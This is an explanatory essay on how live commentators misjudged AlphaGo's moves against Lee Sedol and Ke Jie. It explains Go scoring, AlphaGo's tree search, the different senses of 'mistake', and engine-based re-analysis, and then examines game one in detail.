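# How professional Go commentators judged AlphaGo's moves live, and where they were wrong

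## The matches, the broadcasts and what the commentators could see

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul, though most of the Go world had expected Lee to win. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none in Wuzhen. Professional players explained the games to live audiences in several languages. They were among the people best qualified to judge a game of Go, but the program was stronger than they were. They called some of its strong moves mistakes, and for long stretches of play they could not say who was ahead.

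### How a game of Go is won

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black goes first. Stones do not move, but a player can capture an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. In some positions, called ko, the players could go on capturing a single stone from each other for ever. The rules forbid immediate recapture in a ko, so a player who wants the stone back must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer.

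The aim of Go is to hold more of the board than the opponent. Under the Chinese rules used in the Seoul match, a player scores one point for each of their living stones and one for each empty point those stones surround, which is called territory. White also receives 7.5 points, called komi, because Black has the advantage of moving first. The half point rules out a draw. Black needs at least 185 of the board's 361 points to win.

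Professionals rarely finish a game they know they have lost. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), Lee resigned the last game in Seoul when he was about two and a half points behind and only half-point moves were left. All five games of that match ended in resignation, so there is no official final score to check a commentator's claim that one side led by, for example, three points.

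Valuing a position earlier than that is much harder. A chess player can begin by counting pieces, but halfway through a game of Go a large part of the board belongs to neither player. Suppose Black has a wide ring of stones facing the centre, which players call a framework. If White stays out, it may turn into forty points of territory. If White invades and the invading stones live, most of those points vanish, although Black may gain something elsewhere by chasing them. To say who is ahead, a commentator has to guess how such fights will end and add the guess to the points that are already safe. This gives a point estimate, the number of points by which one side is judged to lead. Small errors in it matter because games can be very close. Ke Jie lost his first game in Wuzhen by half a point.

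The same difficulty held computers back for decades. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, where they write that Go was so hard for machines because of the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of evaluating positions and moves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible board configurations at 10 to the power of 170, more than any person or machine can work through.

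### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, with a method of looking ahead. The policy network gave each possible move in a position a probability of being chosen. It first learned to imitate some 30 million moves that strong amateurs had played on an internet Go server. DeepMind then had versions of this network play one another and used reinforcement learning to make moves that tended to win more likely. The value network estimated who would win from a given position and returned the estimate as a single number. It learned from self-play games with known outcomes.

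The tree search tied the two together. In the version that Silver and colleagues published, AlphaGo began from the position on the board and ran through a great many imagined continuations. At each step of a continuation it picked the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average result of the earlier continuations that went through the move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. When the search reached a position it had not yet examined, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of playing the game out very quickly to the end. It then used this average to update Q and N for every move on the path. When its thinking time ended, it played the move that the search had tried most often.

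The formula helps explain how AlphaGo could choose moves that the commentators found strange. At the start of a search Q carries little information, so P decides where the program looks, and P was learned from human games. A move that people would hardly ever play therefore gets very few visits at first. If those visits go well, Q rises and the search returns to the move more often, so it may eventually get more visits than the moves a human would have considered. The version that played Lee had larger networks than the published one but chose its moves in broadly the same way.

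The search also produced a win estimate, the probability that AlphaGo would win from the current position. The program maximised this probability regardless of the margin of victory. It would choose a line with a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points. It resigned when its estimate fell below 20 per cent. Commentators who counted points were therefore judging moves by a different standard from the program's, and whether a move that gave up points was a mistake depends on which standard is used.

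### The games

AlphaGo's first match against a professional had no commentators. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. (Dan is the scale of Go rank. Professionals run from 1-dan to 9-dan, and amateurs have a separate scale.) DeepMind kept the result secret until it published the paper in January 2016, so other professionals saw the games as finished records, already knowing who had won. They studied these records in the weeks before the Seoul match and, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match Draws Global News Coverage* (2016), largely agreed that the October version would have lost to a top player. Commentators had little other evidence of how AlphaGo played when the first game against Lee began.

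The two public matches ran as follows.

| Game | Date | Black | White | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul 1 | 9 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by resignation | 186 |
| Seoul 2 | 10 March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo by resignation | 211 |
| Seoul 3 | 12 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by resignation | 176 |
| Seoul 4 | 13 March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | Lee by resignation | 180 |
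| Seoul 5 | 15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by resignation | 280 |
| Wuzhen 1 | 23 May 2017 | Ke Jie | AlphaGo | AlphaGo by half a point | 289 |
| Wuzhen 2 | 25 May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | AlphaGo by resignation | 155 |
| Wuzhen 3 | 27 May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | AlphaGo by resignation | 209 |

### Who commented, and for whom

DeepMind streamed all five Seoul games in English on its YouTube channel. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan, explained the play, and Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal and an amateur 3-dan, asked the questions. In its match announcement, Google DeepMind (2016) introduced Redmond as the only Western professional to have reached 9-dan. He also commented on Ke Jie's first game in Wuzhen.

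The American Go Association ran another English stream on its own YouTube channel. Its regular commentator was Kim Myungwan, a Korean 9-dan who lives and teaches in Los Angeles, joined by the association's Andrew Jackson. The two English broadcasts were meant for different audiences. In the American Go E-Journal's *Google DeepMind Challenge Broadcast Update* (2016), Jackson described DeepMind's as the one for a wide audience and said his own would "go deep on the variations". Cho Hyeyeon, also a 9-dan, replaced Kim for game three because he was due to explain the game in person at the Korean Cultural Center in Los Angeles that evening.

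The announcement named four professionals who would take turns commentating in Korean, Yoo Changhyuk, Kim Seong-ryong and Song Taegon, all 9-dan, and Lee Hyunwook, 8-dan. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), which the company updated after each game, quotes a different one of the four for each of games two to five, which is consistent with their taking turns.

| Seoul game | American Go Association stream | Korean commentator whom Google quotes |
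|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kim Myungwan, Andrew Jackson | none |
| 2 | Kim Myungwan | Yoo Changhyuk |
| 3 | Cho Hyeyeon, Andrew Jackson | Lee Hyunwook |
| 4 | Kim Myungwan, perhaps with Lee Hajin | Song Taegon |
| 5 | Kim Myungwan, Andrew Jackson | Kim Seong-ryong |

The evidence for some names in the table is weaker than for others. The names for games one and five of the American stream come from an announcement made beforehand. For game four, they come from viewers' recollections in daal's *Whad did you think of the Sedol-AlphaGo commentaries*, a Go forum thread that began just after the match. One viewer recalled, without being sure of the game, that Kim was joined by Lee Hajin, a professional player who was then secretary general of the International Go Federation. Another remembered an 8-dan explaining game four on Baduk TV, the Korean Go channel. Song is a 9-dan, so at least two Korean professionals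 were probably explaining that game on different broadcasts.

In China, the 9-dan players Gu Li and Ke Jie commented on the first game for the internet companies Tencent and LeTV. Japan had several broadcasts with its own professionals, and a German computer magazine streamed the first game for newcomers.

The Chinese audience was far larger than the English one. DeepMind's English stream peaked at 99,896 simultaneous viewers during game one, according to the British Go Association, and drew over 80,000 for game two. The two Chinese streams of game one reached about 60 million people. A peak and a total reach are different measures, but that difference could not plausibly explain so large a gap. In South Korea, the public broadcaster KBS extended its live coverage of game one from a planned two hours to more than four, which China Daily's *Google's AI takes on Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul*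 (2016) called unusual for Go. By game five KBS had suspended its normal programmes. The blog post *The man machine battle moves beyond the board* (2016) describes lunch restaurants showing the game on televisions where its author had only ever seen soap operas, news and reality shows.

Viewing totals for the whole match are less reliable. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, gives a figure of more than 200 million viewers but doesn't break it down by country or game. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) gives 280 million, but it also places the match's most famous move in the wrong game. Whatever the true total, Redmond's commentary, which is the easiest for an English reader to check today, reached only a small part of the live audience. More people have watched it since, and Let's Play Index's *Match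 1* lists about 3.07 million views for the recording of the first game.

### At the commentary desk

Redmond and Garlock copied each move onto a large demonstration board as it came in. Between moves, Redmond laid out variations, sequences that might follow, and then removed those stones to restore the real position. Commentators persuade the audience mainly through variations. If a move looks bad, they use a variation to show how the opponent punishes it. But a variation contains only moves that the person laying it out has thought of. If the best continuation includes a move that no professional in the room would consider, the refutation on the demonstration board can look complete and still be wrong.

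Commentators had little time to judge most moves. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second periods, and lost a period only by overrunning it. Game one lasted about three and a half hours for its 186 moves, or a little over a minute per move. Some moves took much longer (Lee thought for more than ten minutes after AlphaGo's 102nd move in that game), and during these pauses a commentator could explore a position properly. Late in a game, when both players were in overtime, there might be a minute or less for each move.

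The commentators also had to keep talking. Redmond's audience included complete beginners, and a professional cannot explain what a ko is and read out a fight twenty moves deep at the same time. During game five, Garlock interviewed Lee Hajin on screen for about five minutes, which interrupted the live analysis, according to the British Go Association. In the forum thread, one viewer who had compared three broadcasts found that Baduk TV showed the most variations and DeepMind's channel had more talk. Another noticed that Kim Myungwan sounded exhausted at times.

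The American stream started an hour after play began, and a viewer complained that Kim and Jackson spent much of the early broadcast on old moves while the game was reaching its critical fights. Their remarks about the opening are therefore weaker evidence of how a move struck a professional when it was played, because the game had gone on for dozens of moves by the time they spoke.

The commentators had no engine, a Go program that analyses positions, strong enough to check their judgments. Today an engine can run on an ordinary computer and play better than any professional. In March 2016 the best programs on sale, Zen and Crazy Stone, had beaten 9-dan professionals only with a head start of four or five stones. Redmond could judge a subtle move better than either program. Only AlphaGo could have helped, and DeepMind had not released it. After game five Redmond was still looking forward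 to professionals having AlphaGo "to play at home".

DeepMind's team could follow AlphaGo's win estimate throughout each game, but shared it during play only in occasional Twitter posts by Hassabis. After game two, he told the press conference that the estimate, which the commentators had not seen, had climbed through the second half of the game. Nobody could judge the program's state by watching the person across the table from Lee either, because Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur, was placing its stones. Lee remarked before the match that a player normally senses an opponent's breathing and energy, which he could not do with a machine.

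Redmond had some access to the AlphaGo team between games. In an interview on 11 March, the rest day after game two, he said he had been talking to the programmers and had learned that AlphaGo does not look moves up in a database (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo Edges Lee Sedol in Game 5 to Win Google DeepMind Challenge*, 2016). He reviewed game four with members of the team the night it was played and again over breakfast the next morning. His judgements on those occasions were better informed than anything he said on air, and sometimes contradict it. The statements Google published after each game also came from people who already knew the result. The timing of a comment therefore matters almost as much as its content in assessing how well experts judged AlphaGo.

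## What makes a move a mistake, and who can say

Commentators on the AlphaGo games used the word "mistake" in four senses, often without saying which one they meant. A move could be a mistake because it was unusual, because it worsened the player's position, because it lowered the player's chance of beating this particular opponent, or because the player had not meant to play it. A live verdict can be right in one sense and wrong in another, so anyone checking it first has to work out which sense the commentator meant.

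### Four senses of "mistake"

An unusual move is one that strong players would rarely or never choose. Professionals learn many standard sequences, and a move outside them can look wrong before anyone has worked out what follows, even if it loses nothing. Go teachers long discouraged an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the crossing on the third line from both edges of a corner, because the invader gets a small safe corner while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo played this invasion early in its later games but left out some moves of the textbook sequence. When DeepMind described these games in 2017, it judged the new version sound.

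A move loses something if it leaves the player with a worse result than they could have had, assuming that both sides play perfectly from then on. It doesn't matter whether anyone has played the move before or who the opponent is. But a result can be measured in points or in wins. A move that turns a win by ten points into a win by half a point loses nine and a half points but not the game. Something like this happened in Wuzhen, where five Chinese professionals played as a team against AlphaGo. Near the end they tried a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo gave up far more than that, but it was so far ahead that the points didn't affect the outcome, according to the list of AlphaGo's games on the website of CWI, a Dutch research institute.

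The chance of winning against this opponent depends more on who is playing. If the opponent is tired or short of time, a player who is behind may do well to set a trap that a perfect opponent would see through. A sound move may be a poor choice for someone who can't handle the fight that follows. AlphaGo's win estimate resembles this kind of judgement, but Irpan (2016), a machine-learning researcher who posted notes after each game in Seoul, pointed out that AlphaGo had no model of Lee Sedol. Its search tested moves against an opponent that played like AlphaGo, so the estimate was closer to its chance of beating itself.

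A slip is a move that the player did not intend, such as a stone put on the wrong point. In Seoul a slip could happen in more than one place, because Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones by hand and Redmond and Garlock then copied them onto their own board. The computer scientist Ken Regan, who studies the quality of chess moves, was watching when AlphaGo played move 37 of game two. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan (2016) writes that, as he understood it, Redmond at first took the move for an error in transmission. People can tell whether a move was a slip within a minute or two by checking the real board, but the other three kinds of mistake take much longer to settle.

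### One move judged four ways

In this invented example, White is choosing between two moves late in a close game. Move A settles the last large fight at once. Move B leaves the fight open, which is better for White if nothing goes wrong.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| White's chance of winning | 90% | 80% |
| Margin when White wins | half a point | ten points |
| Margin when White loses | five points | five points |
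| Result with perfect play by both sides | White wins by half a point | White wins by ten points |

Move A gives up nine and a half points compared with perfect play. But B is the mistake if moves are judged by the chance of winning, because it doubles the risk of losing from 10 to 20 per cent. Against a beginner, B might win 99 per cent of the time, and White would have little reason to give up the points. Professionals might play A every day or might never have considered it. If White meant to play B but put the stone on the wrong point, A is a slip, even though it gave White the better chance of winning.

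Go fans were already sharing a version of this example during the Seoul match. Irpan thought it gave the wrong impression of AlphaGo, because the program had no margins of victory to weigh against its chances of winning.

Human players have a good reason to want the ten points. Irpan notes that if a player's count may be off by two points in either direction, a one-point lead may not be a lead at all, and a bigger lead leaves room for errors. A commentator who objected to move A would therefore be giving most human players sensible advice. The objection is wrong only when the player can count the ending more accurately than the commentator can.

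When AlphaGo did give up points, Irpan saw two possible explanations. The search might have missed that the move lowered AlphaGo's chance of winning, which would make the move a real error. Or it might have found that giving up a few points removed the risk of losing many more, which Irpan calls consolidation. The move looks the same in both cases, so a commentator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

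### The result of the game

The simplest evidence of whether a move was a mistake is who won the game, but the result depends on some two hundred moves by both players. The winner may have made a bad mistake and won because the opponent then made a worse one.

Google's report after game five in Seoul mentions an early move that "looked like a mistake" but might have been a creative new idea. Even after AlphaGo had won, DeepMind did not know which it was. The fullest account of the game is *Challenge Match* (2016) by Fan Hui, AlphaGo's first professional opponent. Fan writes that many live commentators had found a problem for Lee by move 57. AlphaGo then played a different move, and a group of its own stones died. Fan calls the choice "foolish" for a human looking for the best move. He also found that AlphaGo's win estimate had hardly changed.

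Twenty-one moves later Lee, who was under attack in another part of the board, made his group safer instead of running out into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have run out in perhaps nine games out of ten, but that his unexpected gains on the left had made him feel he was ahead. If that's right, AlphaGo's strange move helped it win by misleading Lee, which wouldn't show whether the move was sound.

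Irpan advised suspecting that an odd move was consolidation whenever the program went on to win, especially if the move came late in the game. This is a reasonable first guess about a stronger player. Winning is weak evidence about any single move, but the evidence gets stronger over many games. If each move the critics called bad had lost as much as they thought, AlphaGo would have had trouble winning four games out of five.

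### AlphaGo's own estimate

During the Seoul match Regan asked who, other than AlphaGo, could verify what the human commentators were saying. He added that chess programs had found many errors in classic commentaries.

AlphaGo's win estimate is a useful check on the commentators because it came from a stronger player and predates the result. Midway through the second game in Wuzhen, Ke Jie believed he was very close to winning. According to Google (2017), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said afterwards that the program's estimate had been balanced, with Ke slightly better after the opening if anything, and had favoured AlphaGo only towards the end. Ke's position was good, but he was too optimistic about it.

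The estimate is much less useful for finding AlphaGo's own mistakes, because it depends on the moves the program expects to play. If the search has overlooked a better move, the estimate is already based on the worse one and will not fall when AlphaGo plays it. The estimate stayed steady around move 58 of game five, which could mean either that the move was harmless or that AlphaGo had missed something. In game four, the estimate stayed high for several moves after AlphaGo had gone wrong.

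One of AlphaGo's games against itself shows the same weakness. Fan reports in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that the program estimated Black's chance of winning at 56 per cent after move 106. That estimate depended on Black being able to keep attacking in the centre. White's move 136 then changed Black's prospects, and Fan writes that neither side seemed to have foreseen it. By move 168, White's estimated chance of winning had reached 80 per cent. Two copies of one program tend to overlook the same moves, so their agreement is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

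### The commentaries of September 2016

Fan's accounts of these games come from a set of commentaries that DeepMind published six months after the match. Garlock (2016) announced the set on 12 September in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*. Fan wrote the commentaries with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both Chinese 9-dan professionals. They cover the five games against Lee and three that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly before the match.

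Fan had AlphaGo's data, so he could give its win estimate at many points in a game. For game five he reports 56 per cent after move 26, 76 per cent after move 80 and 92 per cent after move 144. He could also show sequences that AlphaGo had expected instead of the moves played. He did not have everything the search had examined, and at one point he regrets that AlphaGo's internal variations are unavailable.

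Gu and Zhou laid out variations by hand, as the live commentators had done, but with far more time. They also used tewari, a method of reordering the moves that led to a position, or removing matching stones of both colours, to see whether one side has wasted a move. The three professionals spent several hours on one White move in the third self-play game. They thought they had explained it until Zhou found a Black reply that refuted their explanation. Then they noticed that White could let Black capture the three stones in question and still do well. A live commentator with only a minute would probably have stopped at the first explanation.

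Commentators often make clear which kind of mistake they mean. Gu and Zhou describe one early exchange in that third game as unusual but say that it loses nothing. Fan says that White's move 126 definitely loses territory and "must be called a mistake", even though White won the game, but he allows that AlphaGo may prefer the clearest line of play.

These commentaries are not an independent check on AlphaGo, however. Earlier in the same game, Gu and Zhou thought White was far ahead and called it "totally onesided". Fan told them that AlphaGo gave White only a 51.5 per cent chance of winning, and they accepted that their feeling had misled them. They may have been right to accept this, but from then on their judgement was no longer independent of the program's. The commentators also knew who had won every game, and DeepMind, which published the work, had an interest in how AlphaGo looked.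 Fan was later a co-author of DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo's successor. Criticisms of AlphaGo in these commentaries therefore carry more weight than praise.

### Checking a move with an engine

Researchers can now check a move with engines made outside DeepMind, but some of the first strong engines after AlphaGo reported only a win estimate. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games with computer analysis, explains that these engines are poorly suited to analyzing human games. Their win estimate swings wildly when the score is close, and they cannot adjust to a different komi.

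KataGo, a free engine that David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), also reports a point estimate. It counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and adds a smaller reward for a larger margin. Wu included the margin reward partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games. The reward favours keeping points that AlphaGo would have given away, so KataGo may mark down a slack move that made no difference to AlphaGo's chance of winning.

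To re-analyse one of the Seoul games, a researcher loads the record into an engine and sets Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5. The engine then searches each position by following a chosen number of imagined continuations, called visits. The researcher can also make the search start from a particular move, so that the engine fully searches a move it would otherwise barely examine. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which uses KataGo to build test positions for language models, does this with 1,000 visits for each candidate move.

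The usual measure of a mistake is then its point loss:

point loss = point estimate after the engine's best move − point estimate after the move played,

with both estimates taken from the side of the player who moved. If White would lead by 2 points after the best move and leads by 0.5 after the actual one, the move lost 1.5 points. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, use nearly the same measure, the change in the point estimate from before a move to after it. In a game that they judged to be between two strong humans without computer help, each player lost about 0.65 points per move on average. In another, where they suspected that both players were consulting an engine, the averages were 0.25 and 0.20.

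Researchers can measure the loss in winning chances instead. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, score a decision as 100 per cent minus the gap between the win estimates for the engine's move and the human's. But the size of that gap depends on when the error occurs. In an example from Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a one-point loss shifts the win estimate by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 near the end. They also describe a game in which Black starts with a large advantage and slowly loses it through small errors. The win estimate stays above 90 per cent for a long time and then collapses, so the last error seems to have decided the game when it was only one of many.

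Point estimates mislead in the opposite way once a game is nearly decided. Most engines begin to give up points freely when their win estimate reaches roughly 98 per cent, because those points don't affect anything they are trying to maximise. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen say this is why people at first took AlphaGo's slack moves for mistakes. A player who is likely to win can even be behind on the point estimate. In the invented example above, move A wins nine games in ten for White, but White's average margin after it is −0.05 points, compared with 7 after move B, so a point estimate would put White very slightly behind after move A. A fair check on a live verdict needs both the win estimate and the point estimate.

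An engine's results also depend on how long it searches, and partly on chance. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed the position at move 37 of game two seven times at each of several visit counts. Short searches ranked the moves rather differently, and the two researchers used 100,000 visits in their later experiments. A casual analysis on a website may use far fewer.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles for which another program can calculate perfect play. In each of the 22 original puzzles, White can win by half a point. With a strong network and a search of 100 visits, KataGo found a correct move about 74 per cent of the time. Its results improved with longer searches and then got worse, and it failed some puzzles at every search length. In matches against the perfect player, starting from an easier set of positions, it kept the win 90.8 per cent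 of the time. The puzzles are artificial, but the results weaken Irpan's presumption that an odd move by a program late in the game is probably right.

Engines also have blind spots. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that even after special training, KataGo misjudged certain ring-shaped groups that amateurs easily learn to handle.

Nobody can calculate perfect play from the middle of a full-sized game, so any judgment of whether a move there lost points is an estimate. Even on much smaller boards, deep analysis can be wrong. The KataGo project publishes *KataGo Opening Books*, collections of deeply analysed openings for boards of up to 9 by 9 lines. The February 2026 update changed the results given for various 9-by-9 openings from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse, and the project says that serious errors almost certainly remain. If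 an engine finds that a move from 2016 lost half a point, the commentator who praised it may still have been right. A ten-point loss is much stronger evidence of a mistake if longer searches and a second engine confirm it.

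## Game one: moves called slack or inexplicable

During the first game in Seoul, many commentators thought Lee Sedol was doing well, and on some Chinese streams they talked as if he had already won. They also criticised several of AlphaGo's moves. But Lee, playing Black, resigned, and the commentators had to decide whether those moves were mistakes he had failed to punish or whether they had misjudged the position themselves.

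### Lee's opening and Black 27

Lee often plays unorthodox moves early in a game to confuse his opponent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*, and he did so here. In Charlie's thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* on the Go forum Life in 19x19, a viewer posted a diagram of the first seven moves during the game and already found the opening interesting. Each player had taken two corners, and Lee had then played move 7 on the right side, between his own corners but much closer to the lower one.

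In a rest-day interview with the American Go E-Journal, Michael Redmond guessed that Lee had wanted to throw the program off with an opening missing from its database, but AlphaGo did not depend on a database. Lee didn't know the opening well, and Redmond thought he got himself into trouble with it.

Redmond traced Lee's trouble to Black 27, which he called an overplay, a move that demands more than the nearby stones can support. AlphaGo fought back. *Match of the Century, Sedol Lee vs AlphaGo* (Gwak, 2016), a report for the student newspaper of the Korean university POSTECH, highlights White 32, which cut Lee's stones apart at the top of the board and led him to give up playing there. The British Go Association also remarked on the early fight, because AlphaGo had played fairly calmly against Fan Hui in October.

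Professionals disagreed about this opening even after the game ended. Jiang Zhujiu, a Chinese 9-dan, told the Chinese news site Phoenix that Lee had begun extremely well, then relaxed and made an uncharacteristic error. Lee said at the press conference that he had gone wrong in the opening and never recovered.

Later analysis supports Lee. Go Magic, a company that teaches Go, reports in *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* that, according to modern engines, the game was comfortable for White from very early on, with a small lead that grew steadily after the first fight. It doesn't name an engine or give a figure for any single move, so its account fits Redmond's verdict on Black 27 but doesn't show how many points the move lost.

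Some of White's early advantage may have had nothing to do with how Lee played. When Garlock announced the commentaries that DeepMind published in September 2016, he quoted their remark that "it is clear from AlphaGo's data that it prefers White". With a komi of 7.5 points, the program's estimate favoured White from the start. A claim that AlphaGo was ahead after ten or twenty moves of game one is therefore weaker evidence about Lee's opening than it seems.

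### White 80 and the area in the lower left

Redmond also doubted some of AlphaGo's early moves. Charles Matthews, an amateur 3-dan who had followed the broadcast, listed these doubts the same day in *Lee Sedol vs Alpha go*, another thread on the forum. Redmond admired the program's timing but disliked its thick play in the upper left, which was slow, though it made its stones very solid. He also disliked that it played elsewhere instead of answering in the lower left, which let Lee approach that corner from both sides. Matthews added that AlphaGo later found a way, apparently a messy one, to gain the initiative in the lower left and move over to the right side. This weakens the complaint about the corner but doesn't settle whether a direct answer would have been better.

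White 80, later in the game, drew the most ridicule. It was an extension, a stone placed next to one of White's own to make a solid line. *古典的胜利* ("A Classical Victory"), a Go fan's essay in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报), says that the move almost immediately set off groans and jeers, and that people called it a big slack move only a machine would play. The fan had spent two or three hours that day following two video streams and the live room of a Go server at the same time. A slack move looks too passive because it gains less than another available move. Gwak also calls White 80 "loose", because it left the lower left open and Lee could take a huge territory there.

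By Black 93, Lee had surrounded a very large area. According to the essayist, the people watching behaved as though Black was certain to win.

The commentators claimed both that White 80 was slack and that Black was winning. The evidence against the second claim is much stronger. The essayist concedes that the area was big, but points out that it was Black's only big one. Black had also used his turn to complete it, so White moved next and could still build large territories in several other places. One of the forum posters described a similar trade, in which AlphaGo let Lee build in the lower left while it made a long wall facing the right side. The wall looked useless as territory at first, but it opened up possibilities on the right, and the poster thought this was where White took the lead.

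Go Magic's summary of the engine analysis supports this, since a White lead that began early and kept growing is inconsistent with a Black win after move 93. The essayist also reports that Google's engineers said after the game that AlphaGo's estimate had favoured the program throughout. This account is second-hand and gives no number, but it agrees with the other evidence.

It is harder to say whether White 80 was slack. If White was eight points ahead and the move lost three of them, a commentator who called it slack would be right, and would be wrong only in adding that Black was now winning. The steadily growing lead that Go Magic reports suggests that White 80 did not give back much, but a lead can grow over a hundred moves and still shrink after one of them. AlphaGo's estimate is a poor check because the program chose the move itself. White 80 may well have lost several points, but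 it very probably did not put Lee ahead.

The essayist defends White 80 differently, arguing that, taken on its own, it looks very much like the style of Lee Chang-ho, a Korean 9-dan famous for quiet moves that protect a lead. Gwak quotes Lee Chang-ho himself as saying that when he feels sure of the large territories he lets his opponent take small groups of stones, and that AlphaGo's style "highly resembles mine". Jiang also compared the second half of game one to Lee Chang-ho's play.

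The comparison weakens the jeer that only a machine would play White 80, but it does not show that the move was good, since Lee Chang-ho could also play too slow a move. If a famous professional had played the same extension, commentators would probably have looked for his reasons before laughing at it.

### The case against the Chinese commentators

White 80 is one example in the essayist's broader complaint that the machine's victory was less shocking than how easily people changed their minds. At any moment, most people commenting, from high-ranked professionals to casual amateurs, could reverse their verdict on the position, and even on whether people or machines were better at Go. They did not seem to have thought the position through, and relied on prejudice, a glance at the board and what everybody else was saying. Many of the invited professionals cracked jokes, judged hastily and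 made fun of the machine, while Redmond, on YouTube, earnestly laid out one variation after another.

All of this is one viewer's account. The essayist doesn't name the Chinese commentators or the two streams, and often treats professionals and people typing in a chat room as one crowd. Gu Li and Ke Jie were explaining the game to large Chinese audiences, but the essay doesn't link either of them to the jeering. Another passage mentions game four, by which time AlphaGo had already won the match, so hindsight may have sharpened the essayist's memory. The essayist also argues more broadly that young Chinese and Korean players care too much about winning and too little about the game itself, and the hasty commentators are a convenient example.

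The essayist's contrast between Redmond and the commentators on the Chinese streams fairly describes their styles, at least if the essayist heard those streams correctly. Laying out variations gives the audience something to check and forces the commentator to look for the opponent's best reply. But it did not make Redmond right about who was ahead. He also objected to AlphaGo's early moves, and his estimate of the score near the end of the game differed greatly from DeepMind's.

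### White 102

AlphaGo played White 102 on the right side, on the third line from the edge and exactly halfway up. Lee's move 7, from his unusual opening, was two lines below it. White was invading an area where Black was strong.

The reactions on the forum show how hard the position was to read. A group in a San Diego coffeehouse was trying to predict the moves, and one of them, posting as Joaz Banbeck, reported that White had begun playing endgame moves. The group guessed that the program thought it had won. Uberdude, an amateur 4-dan from Cambridge, asked whether Banbeck had a time machine, since there was still plenty of fighting to come. Uberdude then looked again at the small-looking White stone near the bottom edge that had probably given Banbeck the idea. Combined with the "spectacular invasion" on the right, it now looked like skilful preparation for killing Black's lower-right corner.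 Banbeck's next post, after the game, was "Sigh...it was right."

On the rest day, two days after the game, Redmond said he had been expecting White 102 because White "had to do something like that". He added that a player needs to read out the continuations before daring to play it. He thought Lee should have been looking at the move too, and may have missed it because he was not treating AlphaGo like a top human player. By then Redmond knew that the invasion had worked, which made it easy to misremember what he had expected. The recording of his broadcast is better evidence, since it would show whether he put the move on the demonstration board before AlphaGo played it. Still, his account is plausible, because an invasion on that side was a natural idea for a professional, and the hard part was calculating whether it worked.

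According to a forum user's translation from Korean, Lee said at the press conference that AlphaGo had surprised him. Just when he thought the game was difficult for both sides, it had played a kind of move that humans do not normally play. The Korean term he used means a do-or-die move that a losing player tries in order to turn the game around. Lee did not give a move number, but the translator thought he meant White 102. Lee also said he would have put his chances of winning the match above 50% if the program had been unable to play such moves, but he now called it 50:50.

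Lee's term implies that White was in trouble, and Redmond's "had to" suggests something similar. If AlphaGo's estimate favoured the program throughout, it would have invaded because its search found that the move worked, not as a gamble. A human professional who is ahead tends to avoid complications, because misreading one fight could lose the game. A commentator who saw White 102 could therefore reasonably infer that White was behind. That inference was wrong because AlphaGo could play the sharpest move on the board while it was winning.

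Lee did not handle the fighting that followed well. Matthews, who had thought AlphaGo was slightly behind for much of the game, concluded that Lee had misplayed the complicated position on the right. Another poster reported that the professionals thought a single error in the lower-right corner had been enough to lose the game. Gwak considers the game decided by move 139.

### The last hour

In Seoul, the Korea Times reported the closing stages as a series of errors by AlphaGo. *AlphaGo defeats top-ranked Lee Se-dol in historic go match*, by Lee and Park, said the game seemed to turn in Lee Se-dol's favour when AlphaGo made some "inexplicable mistakes", which the commentators could not explain. *Machine surpasses human intelligence*, by Yoon, reported that AlphaGo made several mistakes at 4 p.m., three hours into the game, and that Lee Se-dol almost seemed to have seized the chance to win.

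During game one, a BadukTV commentator said live that "it might take AI longer to catch up to humans than we thought", according to *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026), a study of ten years of Korean Go commentary. Kwak does not name the commentator or describe the position on the board, so the remark cannot be matched to a particular move. The remark was cautious but wrong, as AlphaGo won the game.

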